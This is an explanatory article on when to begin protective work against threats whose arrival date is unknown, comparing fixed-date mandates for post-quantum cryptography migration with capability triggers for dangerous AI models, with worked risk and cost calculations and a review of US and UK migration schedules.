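# Fixed dates or capability triggers: preparing for threats whose arrival date is unknown

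## Two ways to prepare for a threat of unknown date

Fixed dates and capability triggers are two ways to decide when protective work must happen if nobody knows when the threat will arrive. Under a fixed date, an organisation must finish the work by a set time, such as the end of 2030, however far the threat has developed. Under a capability trigger, it must act once somebody observes that the threat has reached a stated level. Governments have mostly used fixed dates to prepare for a quantum computer that could break today's encryption. A US national security memorandum, the US National Security Agency's (NSA) schedule and the milestones from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) all set dates. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and some regulators, have mostly used triggers to prepare for models that could help an amateur build a weapon.

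### What a quantum computer would break

Cryptography hides information using mathematical procedures and keys. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists bank logins, calls, chats, Wi-Fi networks and a city's electrical grid among the things cryptography protects. In its simplest form, symmetric encryption, both sides use the same secret key. This works well once they have the key, but a browser and a bank's server with no earlier contact must agree on one while others listen in. Public-key encryption solves this problem. Each party has a public key that everyone can see and a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. In practice, the browser and the server use public-key methods briefly to agree on a shared secret, then switch to symmetric encryption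 for the rest of the conversation.

RSA, the first fully practical public-key algorithm, dates from 1978. It was the only one available when the commercial internet began in 1994, according to computer scientist Steven Bellovin's SMBlog post *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). Its security depends on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. For example, a recipient could choose the primes 3 and 11 and publish their product, 33, together with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power of the private exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4 back. Working out the private exponent requires knowing that 33 is 3 times 11. That is easy to find, but the numbers in real keys commonly run to more than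 600 digits, and no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor one of those in a useful time. Elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer family with smaller keys, relies on a different problem that is hard in a similar way.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method by which a quantum computer could solve both problems. For factoring, the method uses the length of a repeating pattern. For example, dividing successive powers of 10 by 33 leaves the remainders 10, 1, 10, 1, which repeat every two steps. The remainder halfway through the cycle is 10, and the numbers on either side of it, 9 and 11, share the factors 3 and 11 respectively with 33. With a real key, the number of steps before the pattern repeats can have hundreds of digits, which is too many steps for an ordinary computer to work through. A quantum computer calculates with quantum states, which can combine many possibilities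 and interfere with one another like waves. Shor's method arranges the interference so that wrong answers tend to cancel and a measurement reveals the length of the cycle.

Specialists call a machine large and reliable enough to do this to real keys a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, or CRQC. *Promoting United States Leadership in Quantum Computing*, the 2022 White House memorandum also known as NSM-10, uses the near-identical term "cryptanalytically relevant" and lists what such a machine would endanger, including civilian and military communications, the control systems of critical infrastructure, and the security of most financial transactions on the internet. Johnson (2026) reported in early December, in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, that no such machine exists yet and that it could be years before one does. Bellovin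 notes on SMBlog that predictions vary widely on when, or even whether, one will arrive.

A quantum computer would break the step before encryption, in which two parties agree on a key, and the related step in which a device checks who it is dealing with. Symmetric encryption itself survives if its keys are long enough, so a quantum computer should not open a phone with an encrypted disk, as the digital-rights group EFF explains.

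Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) replaces those two steps. It runs on ordinary computers and relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptography standards, released the first finished PQC standards in 2024. The two that matter most here are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The new algorithms can often run on existing hardware, but the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* compares the migration to replacing every lock in a city while the city goes on working.

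No one has proved that the new cryptographic standards are secure. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published AI-assisted results suggesting that the kind of lattice used in these standards is weaker than cryptographers had thought. This has almost no practical effect. Bellovin writes on SMBlog that exploiting the result would take a quantum computer larger than the universe. NIST (2026) assessed the work and remains confident in its standards.

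### Secrecy, signatures and recorded traffic

An eavesdropper can copy encrypted traffic now, store it, and read it once a quantum computer can decrypt it. This practice, called "harvest now, decrypt later", means the threat is already partly present. The NSA warned in a December 2026 advisory that adversaries are already collecting encrypted material for this purpose.

How much that matters depends on how long the information must stay secret, its secrecy life. Bellovin contrasts secrets that the NSA wants to keep for 75 years or more with a personal history of Amazon purchases, which few people would mind a stranger reading 75 years from now. Suppose a diplomat sends a cable in 2026 that must stay secret until 2056, an adversary records it, and a CRQC starts operating in 2040. The cable is then exposed to decryption for the last 16 years of its secrecy life. Even if the foreign ministry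 installs PQC in 2035, five years before the CRQC, that protects only the cables it sends from then on.

Digital signatures fail differently from key agreement. A signature proves where something came from. For example, a software maker signs an update with its private key, and a phone installs the update only if the signature matches the maker's public key. Anyone with a CRQC could compute the private key from the public one and sign malware as the maker. But nobody can use a machine built in 2040 to impersonate a bank customer in 2026, because that login is already over. On this reasoning, signatures have to change before the machine arrives, while key agreement should have changed before anyone first recorded data that must stay secret after that.

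That would make signatures the less urgent job if some equipment did not stay in use for so long. The NSA has a companion phrase, "Trust Now, Forge Later", for the risk that systems will still trust today's keys once their signatures can be forged. A machine tool or a cash register may leave the factory with a verification key fixed in its hardware and keep that key for twenty years. EFF expects this kind of hardware to be among the last to change, as shop payment terminals were when the industry retired SHA-1, an older algorithm used in signatures. Partial upgrades also help less with signatures than with key agreement. Two parties who upgrade their key agreement protect their own conversation from that day, but a system that accepts both old and new signatures remains open to forgery of the old ones. Valsorda (2026), an engineer who maintains widely used cryptographic software, writes in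 *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable trust anchor is left.

Schedules therefore set separate deadlines for key establishment and digital signatures. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), Executive Order 14412, requires US federal agencies to use PQC in their most important systems for key establishment by 31 December 2030 and for digital signatures by 31 December 2031. When EFF reviewed progress on the open internet in spring 2026, key establishment was well ahead of signatures. By the highest of several widely differing measurements, about four in ten websites supported a post-quantum key exchange.

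### Models that acquire dangerous skills

The people building quantum computers know which problem a large enough machine would solve. Developers of general-purpose AI models are less sure what their models will be able to do, because a model trained on an enormous range of text and tasks picks up skills, both useful and harmful, that nobody programmed individually. A developer may have good reason to expect the next model to be better overall without being able to say whether it will be the first to give competent help with, for example, growing a pathogen. So developers test the model for the skill, which it may already have by then.

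Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, considers a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. In the ideal test, researchers would recruit determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant training, give them basic equipment, some money and the model, and ask them to produce and release a weapon. The researchers would then see whether these people succeeded more often than a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers test for dangerous capabilities with substitutes. Participants can attempt the hardest laboratory steps on a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, which is informative but slow and expensive. Researchers can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, note where the advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into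 automated tests. When Karnofsky wrote, the most common method was to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which is much cheaper.

Question-and-answer tests are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them would probably make a poor adviser, but one that does well may still be unable to coach a novice through months of failed experiments. Scores can also be too low, because weak prompting or a lack of tools can hide an ability that a determined user would bring out, or too high, because a model that was trained on similar questions may be reciting the answers. Testers try to correct for the first problem by working hard to get the model's best performance, and for the second by keeping test questions off the public web.

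In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with its rival OpenAI that this kind of testing had exposed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies test for cryptographic ability before release, partly to give defenders time to act. These findings are separate from the lattice results and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The NSA and two other US agencies judged that they pose no "immediate and widespread threat", but nobody with official knowledge has said which algorithms are affected. Valsorda, reasoning carefully but as an outsider, inferred from the pattern of algorithms in the NSA's guidance that the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves have a weakness an ordinary computer could exploit. This would explain why he now treats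 post-quantum signatures as urgent too, since a forger might not have to wait for a quantum computer. Whether or not he is right, the same encryption now faces a second threat whose arrival date is unknown.

### The terms of the choice

The arrival date is the unknown date when the threat becomes real. For encryption, it is the day somebody first has a working CRQC, which may be well before the public hears of it. Lead time is the time from starting the protective work to finishing it. A bank that begins replacing its encryption in 2027 and finishes in 2033 has a lead time of six years. Warning time runs from a signal that people will act on to the arrival of the threat. If a government funds the work only after a laboratory demonstration in 2034, and a CRQC follows in 2036, the warning time is two years, even if the government read an alarming paper in 2031 and did not act on it.

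A calendar mandate requires an organisation to finish an action by a stated date, whatever has happened to the threat by then. An example is the 2030 deadline for key establishment in federal systems. A capability trigger requires action once somebody has observed a stated capability or can no longer rule it out. In AI policy, such a rule is called an if-then commitment. Karnofsky's example for the Carnegie Endowment is that if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it.

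Either design could be used in either field. A government could set a trigger for encryption by giving agencies three years to migrate once anyone had used a quantum computer to factor a number of a stated size. It could also require every large AI developer to meet a given standard of protection against theft by January 2028, whatever its models could do by then.

Under a calendar mandate, organisations pay for protection even if the threat never comes, and they may still pay too late, because the threat could arrive before the deadline. A trigger postpones most of the expense, leaving mainly the cost of monitoring and testing, but it depends on somebody seeing the signal and on enough time remaining to act. Karnofsky stresses that a trigger also has political appeal, because people who think a dangerous capability is imminent and people who think it will never appear can sign the same commitment.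 The first group expects safeguards soon, while the second expects little more than some testing.

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is a poor guide to the timing of the move to PQC, though it is the usual comparison for a compulsory upgrade of the world's computers. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so 2000 would look like 1900, and everybody knew when the main failure would come. The deadline for PQC has to be chosen, and organizations have chosen different dates. TechRadar's *The quantum countdown* gives 2029 for Google's own migration, 2034 for the G7 and 2035 for the NCSC. Y2K also had no equivalent of harvested traffic, as EFF points out. A program repaired in December 1999 was as safe as one repaired in 1996, but each year of delay in upgrading encryption adds to the traffic an adversary may have stored to decrypt later. Moving too fast is also risky. Soghoian (2026),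 in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears that alarm over the AI findings will lead to an upgrade on the scale of Y2K without its years of planning and testing, and that important systems will go down during the changeover.

When a threat's arrival date is unknown, planners must decide whether fixed dates or capability triggers leave less risk for their cost. The risk includes harm done before the protection is in place and harm caused by installing it in a hurry. The cost includes money spent years before it was needed or on a danger that never came.

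## Working out how early the work must begin

### Mosca's inequality

*Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015), by Michele Mosca of the University of Waterloo, gives the standard way to work out a starting date for encryption. Let x be the number of years the information must stay secret (its secrecy life), y the number of years the migration to new encryption takes (its lead time), and z the number of years until there is a quantum computer that can break the old encryption (a CRQC). If x + y is greater than z, some information will become readable while it still needs to be secret, because an organisation goes on using the old encryption until the migration ends, y years from now, and the last information it sends that way must stay secret for another x years.

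Suppose a health service sends patient records over the internet in 2026. The records must stay secret for 20 years, and replacing the encryption will take eight. If a CRQC arrives in 2041, z is 15, well below 20 + 8. The service will send its last record under the old encryption in 2034. Anyone who copied that record could read it from 2041, 13 years before its secrecy life ends in 2054. To avoid all exposure, the service would have had to begin in 2013, 11 years before NIST finished the first PQC standards. It can no longer protect every record, but each year it cuts from the migration protects another year's records. A shop's payment terminal is an easier case, because it only has to reject forged messages at the moment they arrive. Its x is zero, so an eight-year replacement could start as late as 2033.

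The inequality's weak point is z, because nobody knows its value. Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, describes the inequality as a binary rule applied to a point estimate. The health service fails if z is 27 and passes if z is 29, although no forecaster could distinguish between those two estimates. The rule also treats one day of exposure as the same failure as 13 years.

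### What experts expect

Mosca has also tried to put probabilities on z, through a survey that the Global Risk Institute in Toronto has published every year since 2019. The newest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, came out in March 2026 and reports a 28–49% chance of a CRQC within 10 years and a 51–70% chance within 15. The survey asked 26 specialists how likely it was that somebody would build a quantum computer able to factor a 2048-bit RSA number in under 24 hours. They chose bands of probability instead of exact figures, so each result is a range, with the lower number based on the bottoms of the bands and the higher number on the tops. The report calls the higher number "optimistic", meaning about the chances of building the machine.

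Opinion has moved quickly. A year earlier, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) put the 10-year chance at 19–34%. Some of the rise may be noise. The security consultant Marin Ivezic (2026), in a review also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, points out that the number of respondents fell from 37 in 2023 to 26 and that the middle band spans 30% to 70%, so two or three people changing their minds can shift the average noticeably.

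Other limits of the survey suggest that the danger could be closer. None of the respondents works in China, and most of those who answered a question about secret research thought such research could change the timeline by two years or more. The survey covers only RSA, while Ivezic notes that elliptic-curve keys need roughly half as many physical qubits, the basic components of a quantum computer. After the experts answered, several papers sharply reduced the estimated size of the machine needed. On the other hand, Mosca and Piani disclose in the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) that they work for evolutionQ, which sells quantum-safe products.

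*Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the quantum threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, treats 2035 as an optimistic date for a CRQC. The date is uncertain partly because it is unclear how large a machine an attacker would need. The study estimates that breaking the elliptic-curve cryptography behind both currencies would take between half a million and 320 million physical qubits. The best machines of 2026 have about a thousand.

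A planner with a range of arrival dates can estimate how much risk a deadline leaves. In *GAUGE*, Gupta and Rana (2026) did this for NIST's proposal to end the use of vulnerable algorithms after 2035, allowing three more years for migration. They calculated an 18% chance of exposure for information that must stay secret for five years and 83% for information that must stay secret for 30. The 18% looks too low, since it implies a far later arrival than the newest survey does. If the threat had a steady 5% chance of arriving each year from 2026, the figures would be about 57% and 88%. Either way, a single deadline leaves long-lived secrets at much greater risk than short-lived ones.

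### Comparing a date with a trigger

Arrival probabilities are not enough to choose between a date and a trigger, because how well a trigger works also depends on how much warning the threat gives. Suppose the threat arrives T years from now and gives W years of warning, and the protective work takes L years.

A plan that starts in year s and takes L years finishes in year s + L, so it fails if the threat arrives in a year T before then (T < s + L). A calendar mandate normally names the finishing date, in which case s is that date minus L.

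A plan that waits for a signal has W years to finish the work, unless W is longer than T. In that case the signal has already come, so the work starts today and has only T years. The plan therefore fails if the shorter of W and T is less than the lead time L, or min(W, T) < L.

A combined plan starts in year s or at the signal, whichever comes first. It fails only if both T < s + L and min(W, T) < L.

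To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose the threat has a constant 5% yearly chance of arriving, and the date plan starts in three years. Warning times average three years and follow an exponential distribution, in which short warnings are common and long ones rare. They are also independent of the arrival date. The 5% is consistent with the expert survey, since it implies a 39% chance of arrival within 10 years and 53% within 15. The three-year warning is simply an assumption. The chances of failure are then:

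| Plan | Work takes 8 years | Work takes 6 months | Work takes 6 months, secrecy life 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 33% | 2% | 41% |
| Start in year 3 | 42% | 16% | 49% |
| Wait for a signal | 95% | 17% | 98% |
| Start at whichever comes first | 42% | 5% | 49% |

At this rate, the chance that the threat has still not arrived after t years is e^(−0.05t). For the eight-year job, the date plan finishes in year 11, so its chance of finishing before the threat arrives is e^(−0.55), or about 58%. The trigger plan succeeds only if the warning lasts at least eight years, which has a 7% chance, and the threat is at least eight years away, which has a 67% chance. The chance of both is less than 5%.

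Every plan fails if the threat arrives before the work could be finished with an immediate start. This is the only risk in the "start now" row, and each of the other plans adds another. Under the date plan, waiting three years adds 9 percentage points of risk for the eight-year job and about 14 for the six-month job. The trigger plan adds the risk that the warning is shorter than the work. A warning that averages three years has a 93% chance of being shorter than eight years, but only a 15% chance of being shorter than six months.

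The ranking therefore depends heavily on lead time. Under these assumptions, the trigger does better than the date only if the average warning time is longer than L / (0.05 × s). With s = 3, that is about 3.3 years for the six-month job and 53 years for the eight-year job. Combining the two plans helps when the work is quick, because acting on the signal can get the work finished in time if the threat comes before the date, and keeping to the date can do so if the signal comes late. When the work takes eight years, the signal almost never comes early enough to finish it, so the combined plan performs about as well as the date alone.

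The results for slow work do not depend much on the constant 5% rate. Shaw fitted curves to the two ends of the expert survey's ranges, and these give even odds of a CRQC after 10.2 and 14.8 years. With these curves, the date plan for the eight-year job fails 33% to 54% of the time, and starting now fails 19% to 39% of the time. The three idle years add 13 to 15 percentage points to the chance of failure, instead of 9, because the chance of arrival in Shaw's curves is low at first and then rises.

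The results for quick work depend more on assumptions about the warnings. If every warning lasted exactly three years, a trigger for the six-month job would fail only 2% of the time, much less often than the date. But short warnings may tend to come with early arrivals, as they would if a sudden breakthrough caused both. In the worst case, all the short warnings would occur in the scenarios where the date is also too late, and the combined plan would fail 16% of the time, no better than the date alone. There is some reason to worry about this with quantum computers. Google's *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that research may become less open as a CRQC gets closer, and that late entrants may make a rapid final push.

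If information must stay secret for x years, the upgrade must be finished x years before the threat arrives. The calculation is the same with L + x in place of L, and for a plan that starts today it gives Mosca's inequality. The last column of the table covers a six-month upgrade for information that must stay secret for ten years. Waiting for a trigger then has a 98% chance of failure, up from 17% without the secrecy requirement, because a useful signal would have to come ten and a half years before the machine. A trigger is therefore a poor way to protect long-lived secrets, even when the upgrade is quick. Failure here means that some information becomes readable too early, which may be a small part of the total.

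### The cost of starting early

Starting now always has the lowest chance of failure, but it also means paying sooner. Suppose the migration costs C, paid when the work starts, and a threat that arrives before the work is finished does damage D. If money earns interest at a rate r, delaying the work by a year saves rC, a year's interest on the migration budget.

In return, protection comes a year later. A plan that would have finished in year s + L leaves the organisation exposed for one more year. The chance that the threat arrives in that particular year is f(s + L), where f is the arrival density, the probability per year seen from today. The loss would come about L years after the start of the work, so discounting reduces it by a factor of e^(−rL). The organisation should start once the expected loss from another year's delay is more than the interest saved:

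f(s + L) × D × e^(−rL) > r × C

For example, the US government expects to spend about $7.1 billion on moving its civilian systems to PQC between 2025 and 2035, according to The Quantum Insider's *The Financial Impact of Delaying PQC Migration* (2026). If it paid all of that at the start, with interest at 3%, a year's delay would save $213 million. Suppose the work takes eight years and the damage from being late would be ten times the cost, or $71 billion. Discounted over those eight years, the damage is worth about $56 billion when the work starts. The $213 million is about 0.4% of this, so the government should start once the chance of a CRQC arriving in the year after the work would finish reaches about 0.4%.

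The forecasts are well above the threshold. With a constant 5% yearly rate, the chance of arrival eight years from now is 3.4% a year, about nine times the threshold. Shaw's curves give between 4% and 5%. Even a much more sceptical forecast, with only a 10% chance of a CRQC within ten years, implies about 1% a year on average. At the 5% rate, an eight-year migration would be worth starting today even if the damage were only about 1.14 times the cost.

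The threshold hardly changes with lead time. For a six-month job it is about 0.3% a year instead of 0.4%. Lead time does change which year matters. An organisation with eight years of work ahead has to consider the chance of arrival in 2034, while one that can finish in six months only has to consider 2027. Shaw's curves put the chance of a CRQC in the first year at between 0.4% and 2.4%, so at the low end the six-month job is close to the point where waiting makes sense. However, the curves are fitted to answers about 10 and 15 years, so they are not a reliable guide to next year.

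Small probabilities can therefore justify a large programme, but some are too small to do so. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) also replaces Mosca's z with a range of dates, by estimating how long each area of quantum research needs to reach its target and using the slowest. It concludes that any chance at all of a CRQC arriving within the secrecy life makes migration rational today. This goes too far, because a one-in-a-million chance would not justify spending $7.1 billion to avoid $71 billion of damage.

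In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, Valsorda (April 2026) argued more carefully that the question is whether anyone can be sure a CRQC will not exist by 2030. He did not see how a non-expert could put the chance of one existing by then below 1%. One per cent over four years is about 0.25% a year. At that rate, a three-year job is worth starting now if the damage would be at least about 13 times the cost, which is easy to believe for software that a large part of the internet depends on. Much of that damage would fall on users, though, so a company that counts only its own losses will use a smaller D and start later.

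Since D and C vary, so does the right date. Thom Wiggers, in PQShield's *On Quantum Timelines*, suggests that each organisation should set its own "Q-Day" at the point where the risk of a CRQC exceeds the risk it is willing to take. On this reading, Google and Cloudflare have set 2029 targets for their own migrations because they can no longer confidently rule out a CRQC by then, not because they predict one.

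### When waiting is worth more

The start rule assumes that a year's delay saves only interest, but delay can also bring information. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines the choice between preserving a wilderness and developing it. A preserved area can still be developed later, but development cannot be undone. If people may learn more about what the wilderness is worth, that flexibility gives preservation an extra value, which a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

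The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar argument about business investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains that a firm usually cannot recover the money it invests, but can often postpone the investment until it knows more about prices and costs. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how this argument relates to quasi-option value.

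An encryption upgrade fits the description, since nobody can recover the money spent on replacing hardware and on engineers' time. Suppose that a migration costs $100 million and takes eight years, and that being late would cost $1 billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-five chance that anyone can build a CRQC at all and, if it is possible, a 5% chance that one arrives in the extra year of exposure that a delay would cause. The overall chance is therefore 1%, which is above the 0.4% threshold, so under the start rule it is better to begin now. Delay would save $3 million in interest but add about $8 million in expected damage.

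Suppose that an experiment within the next year will settle whether a CRQC is possible. There is an 80% chance that the organisation will learn it does not need to migrate, which would save the whole $100 million. Waiting would therefore save about $80 million on average, far more than the $8 million of extra risk. The prospect of an answer reverses the decision, even though the probabilities and costs are the same as before.

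Real research seldom gives such a clear answer. Under the earlier assumptions (an eight-year job, a 5% yearly rate of arrival and damage of ten times the cost), waiting a year is worthwhile only if the chance that the year's news will show the migration to be unnecessary is at least about one in four. A disappointing result from one laboratory would not show this, since other groups are trying different designs. The possibility of learning that the machine is closer than expected does not make waiting more attractive either, because the organisation would then wish it had started earlier.

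Falling costs are another reason to wait. If better tools made the migration 10% cheaper each year, the threshold would rise from about 0.4% to 1.7% a year. That is still below the 3.4% in the example but above the sceptical forecaster's 1%, so the sceptic could reasonably wait. Costs can also rise if many organisations put off the work and then compete for the same engineers.

The option to wait also applies mainly to the expensive parts of a migration. An organisation can list where it uses public-key encryption, or test the new algorithms on a few systems, for a small part of the full cost. Both steps shorten the lead time for the rest and provide information about costs that the organisation would not get by waiting.

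Damage, like spending, can be irreversible, which favours acting early. Which effect is stronger depends on the case. The economist Charles Sims says the irreversibility of spending often has the larger effect in environmental policy, but he leaves open whether this holds when crossing a tipping point does permanent damage. With encryption, some of the damage builds up during the delay, because adversaries can copy traffic now and nobody can take the copies back. Shaw describes how the researcher Baradziej compared four kinds of model for timing a migration and traced their different recommendations to how they represent the CRQC's arrival, what discount rate they use, and whether they treat interception as a present harm. If interception is already happening, waiting reduces the benefits of migration.

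In Shaw's own model, each year's delay costs roughly the value of that year's traffic, multiplied by the share an adversary can record and the chance that a CRQC arrives while the traffic still needs to be secret. Shaw also adjusts for information that ordinary hackers would probably steal first. For the registration data in MOSIP, an open-source national identity system, the cost came to about $801,000 a year, compared with $10,000 from ordinary breaches, largely because Shaw assumed that the data must stay secret for 50 years. Counting the quantum threat moved this data from sixth to first in the order of work, but it did not change the order for a banking system with records lasting 5 to 15 years.

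Shaw took these inputs from public documents, not from the organisations that run the systems, so the dollar figures are only illustrative. But in this model the arrival date explained 3–17% of the uncertainty in the cost of delay, while the value of the information and the amount of new data each year explained 73–91%. An organisation may therefore learn more about when to start by examining its own data than by waiting for a better forecast of the first CRQC.

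All of these calculations assume the planner cannot change the arrival date. That is reasonable for a bank preparing for a quantum computer, but less so for an AI developer preparing for its own next model. If the safeguards are late, the developer can gain time by holding the model back, at least until a competitor releases one with the same ability.

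## Setting a date: the post-quantum migration schedules

Most plans for moving to PQC refer to at least one of four official schedules: the US memorandum NSM-10, the NSA's CNSA 2.0, the milestones from Britain's NCSC, and the NIST report IR 8547. The year 2035 appears in three of them but means something different in each. NSM-10 sets it as a goal, the NCSC's guidance recommends it as a finishing date, and IR 8547 gives it as the last year in which NIST's standards will allow the old algorithms.

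### What has to be finished

NSM-10, which President Biden signed in May 2022, set the goal of "mitigating as much of the quantum risk as is feasible by 2035". This commits agencies to very little. The memorandum does not define "feasible", so an agency with half its systems unprotected at the end of 2035 could argue that it had done what it could. The goal also doesn't include a percentage or a list of systems that an auditor could check.

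The clauses on inventories are much firmer. Within a year, and every year after that, each civilian agency had to submit a list of its systems that a CRQC could break, with particular focus on those whose loss or corruption would do the most harm. Agencies that run national security systems, which include those for intelligence, military command and classified information, had to document every use of vulnerable cryptography and report it to the NSA. Officials can easily check whether an agency has submitted its list. In 2022, the White House could also set a date for this work because it needed no new technology. For the same reason, it could require national security systems to add extra symmetric keys to their vulnerable key exchanges, where appropriate, by the end of 2023.

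NSM-10 binds only federal agencies. Companies and state governments get advice and a working group, but no deadline. Even for agencies, the work depends on funding from Congress, and nobody outside the government can sue over a missed date. According to *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026*, federal policy required agencies to prepare for four years but set no enforceable deadline for finishing. Executive Order 14412 then set one for the most important systems.

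### Clocks that start with a standard

Some of the duties in NSM-10 have no calendar date, because the replacement algorithms were still unfinished in 2022. The White House tied these duties to the publication of standards:

- NIST had 90 days from its first PQC standards to propose a timetable for retiring the old algorithms.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, had a year from the same standards to require upgrade plans from civilian agencies.
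- The NSA had 180 days from issuing its own standards to publish a timetable for national security systems, and the agencies running those systems had a year to submit plans.

The condition in these clauses concerns the remedy rather than the threat, although the clauses resemble capability triggers. A breakthrough in quantum computing would not have started the countdown to any of the deadlines.

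NIST met the first deadline almost to the day. It published its standards on 13 August 2024 and opened a proposed timetable for comment on 12 November, 91 days later. If the White House had set a calendar date for the timetable in 2022, it would have had to guess when the cryptographers would finish.

The drawback is that a late standard delays everything that depends on it. The White House also wanted as many systems as possible to move off the old cryptography within ten years of the first standards. Those came out in August 2024, so the ten years end in August 2034, which fits the 2035 goal. If NIST had found a serious flaw and published three years later, the ten years would have run until August 2037. The 2035 goal would not have changed, so agencies would have had about eight years to do the work instead of ten.

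Until the standards came out, civilian agencies could test commercial PQC products but could not buy them for their working systems. This kept them from spending money on algorithms that might still change. However, the White House also advised agencies to switch only once commercial products had implemented the finished standards, and it set no date for those products to be ready. Suppliers might therefore wait for orders while their customers wait for products. The NSA's schedule addresses this problem with a purchasing rule.

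### From "prefer" to "exclusively use"

CNSA 2.0, short for Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0, is the list of algorithms that the NSA approves for national security systems. It covers equipment already in service as well as new products, as the NSA explains in its FAQ. When the NSA announced the suite in September 2022, it set separate dates for different types of product:

| Type of product | Support and prefer by | Exclusively use by |
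|---|---|---|
| Software and firmware signing | 2025 | 2030 |
| Web browsers, web servers and cloud services | 2025 | 2033 |
| Traditional network equipment, such as routers | 2026 | 2030 |
| Operating systems | 2027 | 2033 |
| Niche equipment, such as devices with little computing power | 2030 | 2033 |
| Custom applications and older equipment | No separate date | Update or replace by 2033 |

A product that "supports and prefers" the new algorithms can run them and chooses them by default, but can still fall back on the old ones. "Exclusively use" means there is no fallback. Suppose an embassy's router connects to one at the foreign ministry. In the first stage, the embassy's router offers ML-KEM but accepts an elliptic-curve exchange if the ministry's router supports nothing newer. In the second stage, the embassy's router refuses to connect to a router that doesn't support ML-KEM.

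Without the first stage, every organisation would have to switch on the same day or lose contact with those that had not. But the fallback also leaves connections open to a downgrade attack. If an attacker can make one router appear unable to use the new algorithms, both routers may return to the old ones. A schedule that set only a "prefer" date would therefore never complete the migration.

Software and firmware signing comes first because a device's method of checking signatures is hard to change later. Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024) quotes the NSA's instruction to start that transition immediately. Browsers are much easier to update, but they must connect to many servers, which may be why they can keep a fallback until 2033.

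A 2025 update to CNSSP 15, the policy that makes the suite binding, added simpler default dates. New purchases must comply from 1 January 2027. By the end of 2030, agencies must phase out equipment and services that cannot support the new algorithms, and by the end of 2031 they must use those algorithms. In a March 2026 presentation, the NSA's Morgan Stern described these dates as defaults and allowed for separate timelines for some products (Stern, 2026).

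This confuses suppliers, who can find three final dates for the same systems. Encryption Consulting gives the end of 2033, the last of the original product dates. Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography* gives 2035, from NSM-10. Unless a product has its own timetable, the date to plan for is the end of 2031.

### Deprecated, then disallowed

NIST's schedule applies to algorithms rather than products. It appears in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (IR 8547, by Moody, Perlner and colleagues), which NIST published in final form on 27 October 2026. After 2030, NIST will deprecate the public-key algorithms that a quantum computer could break, and after 2035 it will disallow them.

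The draft by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) defines "deprecated" and "disallowed". An organisation may keep using a deprecated algorithm, but doing so carries some security risk, which the data owner must examine and decide whether to accept. Once NIST disallows an algorithm, nobody following its standards may use it to protect anything new. A further category, "legacy use", lets people decrypt old files and check old signatures. Without this exception, a ban could leave an agency unable to read its own archives.

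The five years between the two stages give lower-risk systems and older technology more time, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). During those years, whoever owns the data must judge the risk. A parks department that holds little confidential data might reasonably keep a deprecated algorithm until 2034, but a hospital should not.

In the draft, NIST planned to deprecate only the weaker keys, such as 2048-bit RSA, after 2030. It had earlier intended to ban those keys from January 2031, but softened the plan because their users would be moving to PQC in the same years. Stronger keys, including 256-bit elliptic curves, would have stayed fully acceptable until 2035. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the final version deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030 at every approved key size.

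That rules out an option the draft allowed. An agency could have moved from 2048-bit RSA to a 256-bit elliptic curve and had no deprecated algorithms until 2035, although a quantum computer would break both. Similarly, under the 2025 update to CNSSP 15, catching up with the older CNSA 1.0 standard was no longer enough. The owner of a system that had not met even that standard had six months to reach CNSA 2.0, or 90 days to request a waiver.

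### Who must comply

The NCSC published its milestones in March 2025. Organisations should find out where they use vulnerable cryptography and draw up a plan by 2028, finish the most important upgrades by 2031, and migrate everything by 2035. *NCSC*, a summary from the Italian research foundation FBK, lists telling suppliers what the organisation will need from them as one of the 2028 tasks.

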